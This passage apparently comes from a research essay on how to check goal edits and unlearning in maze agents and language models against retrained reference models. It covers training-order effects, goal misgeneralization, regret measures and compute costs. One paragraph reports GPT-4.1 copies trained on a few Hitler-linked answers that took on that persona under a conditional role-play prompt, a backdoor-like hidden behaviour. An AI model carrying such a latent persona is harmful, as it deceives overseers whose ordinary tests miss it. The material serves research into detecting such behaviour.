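| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +1.8 | −0.6 | −18.1 | −55.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +5.9 | −7.5 | −22.5 | +0.7 | 28.4 |

Yu and colleagues report the variation as over 20 percent, and four of the five models exceed that here. No position was consistently best for mathematics. The speed of forgetting was more consistent, as models that had learned the refusals last forgot them most slowly in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method.

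Training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3.2 3B two wordings of an unsafe answer, then made it unlearn one. In two of the six training orders, the other wording also became much less likely.

These experiments compare training orders with each other and include no retrained model, so they don't show how far any unlearned model was from a retrained one. The result also applies only to methods that unlearn using just gradients on the data to be forgotten, not to those that also use the remaining data or prepare for unlearning during the original training.

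### What carries over to goal edits

Most goal edits fall outside the theorem, since they use a new reward or examples of the new behaviour. The exponential growth comes from gradient ascent and needn't occur with other edits. In the same linear model, adding a fixed vector v to both sets of weights gives

(θ_AB + v) − (θ_BA + v) = θ_AB − θ_BA.

The same edit leaves the difference between the two models unchanged. If that difference is already too large for both models to be close to one reference, the edit can't succeed on both.

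Ordinary fine-tuning on new data replaces I + M with I − M, where M now comes from the new data. With small steps, this shrinks the difference in directions that the new data cover and leaves other directions unchanged. Two fine-tuned references can therefore agree on all their new training data and still differ elsewhere, much as Brown and Young's agents kept their preference for objects that no longer appeared.

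A sensible precaution is to compare each edited agent with a reference fine-tuned from the same original, and to repeat the comparison for originals with different training histories. Averaging the results across histories would hide whether the edit works for only some of them.

Even with the same data in the same order, references can differ widely outside the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with a few answers that fitted Hitler's biography. During training, they added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, which was meant to stop the model from taking on that identity in general. This largely worked in nine copies when they were tested without any such instruction. But when the copies were told to be funny while role-playing, some never called themselves Hitler and others did so in up to 90 percent of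 answers. The spread across seeds therefore needs to be measured in unusual situations as well as ordinary ones.

### Failing with the right goal

An edited agent can also fail the test because retraining changed things unrelated to the goal, such as which of several equally short routes the agent takes.

Details of the reward can also create habits. Brown and Young gave 1 point for reaching the object and took away 0.1 for every other move, whereas the coin agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. An edited agent whose original training had no penalty for moving might wander more than a reference trained with one, even if both are heading for the same square.

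Fine-tuning can also make an agent pursue new kinds of object. Brown and Young found that agents trained on a greater variety of colours and shapes pursued more kinds of object. A fine-tuned reference might therefore stop for objects that an edited agent correctly ignores.

Regret is a useful second measure because it treats equally short routes as equally good. If the edited agent's regret on the target objective is no higher than the reference's in mazes where the old and new goals conflict, the evidence that it pursues the target goal is at least as strong as it is for the reference, however different their moves are. High regret is harder to interpret because the agent may be pursuing the wrong goal or pursuing the right one badly.

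Mazes with two objects help separate those explanations, because the agent's choice between them depends less on how efficiently it moves. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches some object before time runs out. The researcher should therefore record both which object the agent reaches and how long it takes.

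Langosco and colleagues use a more formal method, comparing how likely an agent's run is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how likely it is if the agent is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation treated every square as a possible goal, which quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

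### Why one study chose another standard

*Reinforcement Unlearning* rejects the retrained agent as its standard for forgetting an environment. In its experiments, an agent retrained from scratch without that environment performed almost as well there as the original agent, because it had learned to avoid obstacles and find targets in other environments. The paper's own gradual method raised the average number of steps in the forgotten grid from 19.3 to 55.8, with little change in most of the other grids.

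The low performance isn't clearly better for privacy, the paper's main concern. If an agent does well in every similar environment except one, that may reveal which one somebody asked it to forget. The paper also still relies on comparison, because it measures how well the agent forgot partly by whether a statistical test fails to distinguish the unlearned agent from a "retained" agent. As usual with such tests, too little data makes success easier.

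If ordinary retraining doesn't produce the behaviour a researcher wants, a better response may be to train the reference on a different objective. For one of the paper's baselines, the researchers retrained another agent from scratch, rewarding good performance in the remaining environments and bad performance in the forgotten one, and it did perform worse in the forgotten one. For the maze agent, a reward for reaching a new square is enough if the aim is to redirect it, but a reference meant to avoid cheese needs a penalty for reaching it.

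### The cost of a reference

Training a reference takes little compute for a maze agent but a lot for a large language model. Brown and Young could train 298 agents with 4.8 million weights each. Yu and colleagues say that for current language models, going back over even a small part of the retained data takes too much compute. Fine-tuning three original agents with five seeds each would take 15 runs, not counting controls or training from scratch.

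Fine-tuning a large model costs far less than training it from scratch, so a fine-tuned reference is often the only realistic choice. But it is also the most likely to keep an old goal.

An obvious objection is that anyone who can train the reference could use it and discard the edited agent. For a single agent, this objection is often right. If a developer has trained a reference and checked its goal carefully, an edited copy that is merely similar has little to offer, unless the developer needs to switch the new goal on and off.

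The objection is weaker when the purpose is to test an editing method. A researcher who wants to give an agent a hundred different goals might train references for ten of them and, if the edit passes on those ten, use it for the other ninety. Or the researcher might test the method on small models and then apply it to a large one.

How well small cases predict larger ones is uncertain. Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents with one training stage, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. The average KL divergence between predicted and actual choices was 0.19, compared with 0.38 when every outcome was predicted to be equally likely. This is encouraging, but the agents, mazes and training algorithm were otherwise the same.

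Other results are less reassuring. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, training order changed the effect on mathematics by 12 points in one model and 57 in another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed ten times as many revealing levels in some mazes as in others. A researcher relying on small cases should test several sizes and kinds of agent, look for a trend in how closely the edited agents match the retrained ones, and reserve enough of the budget for at least one reference at the largest affordable size.
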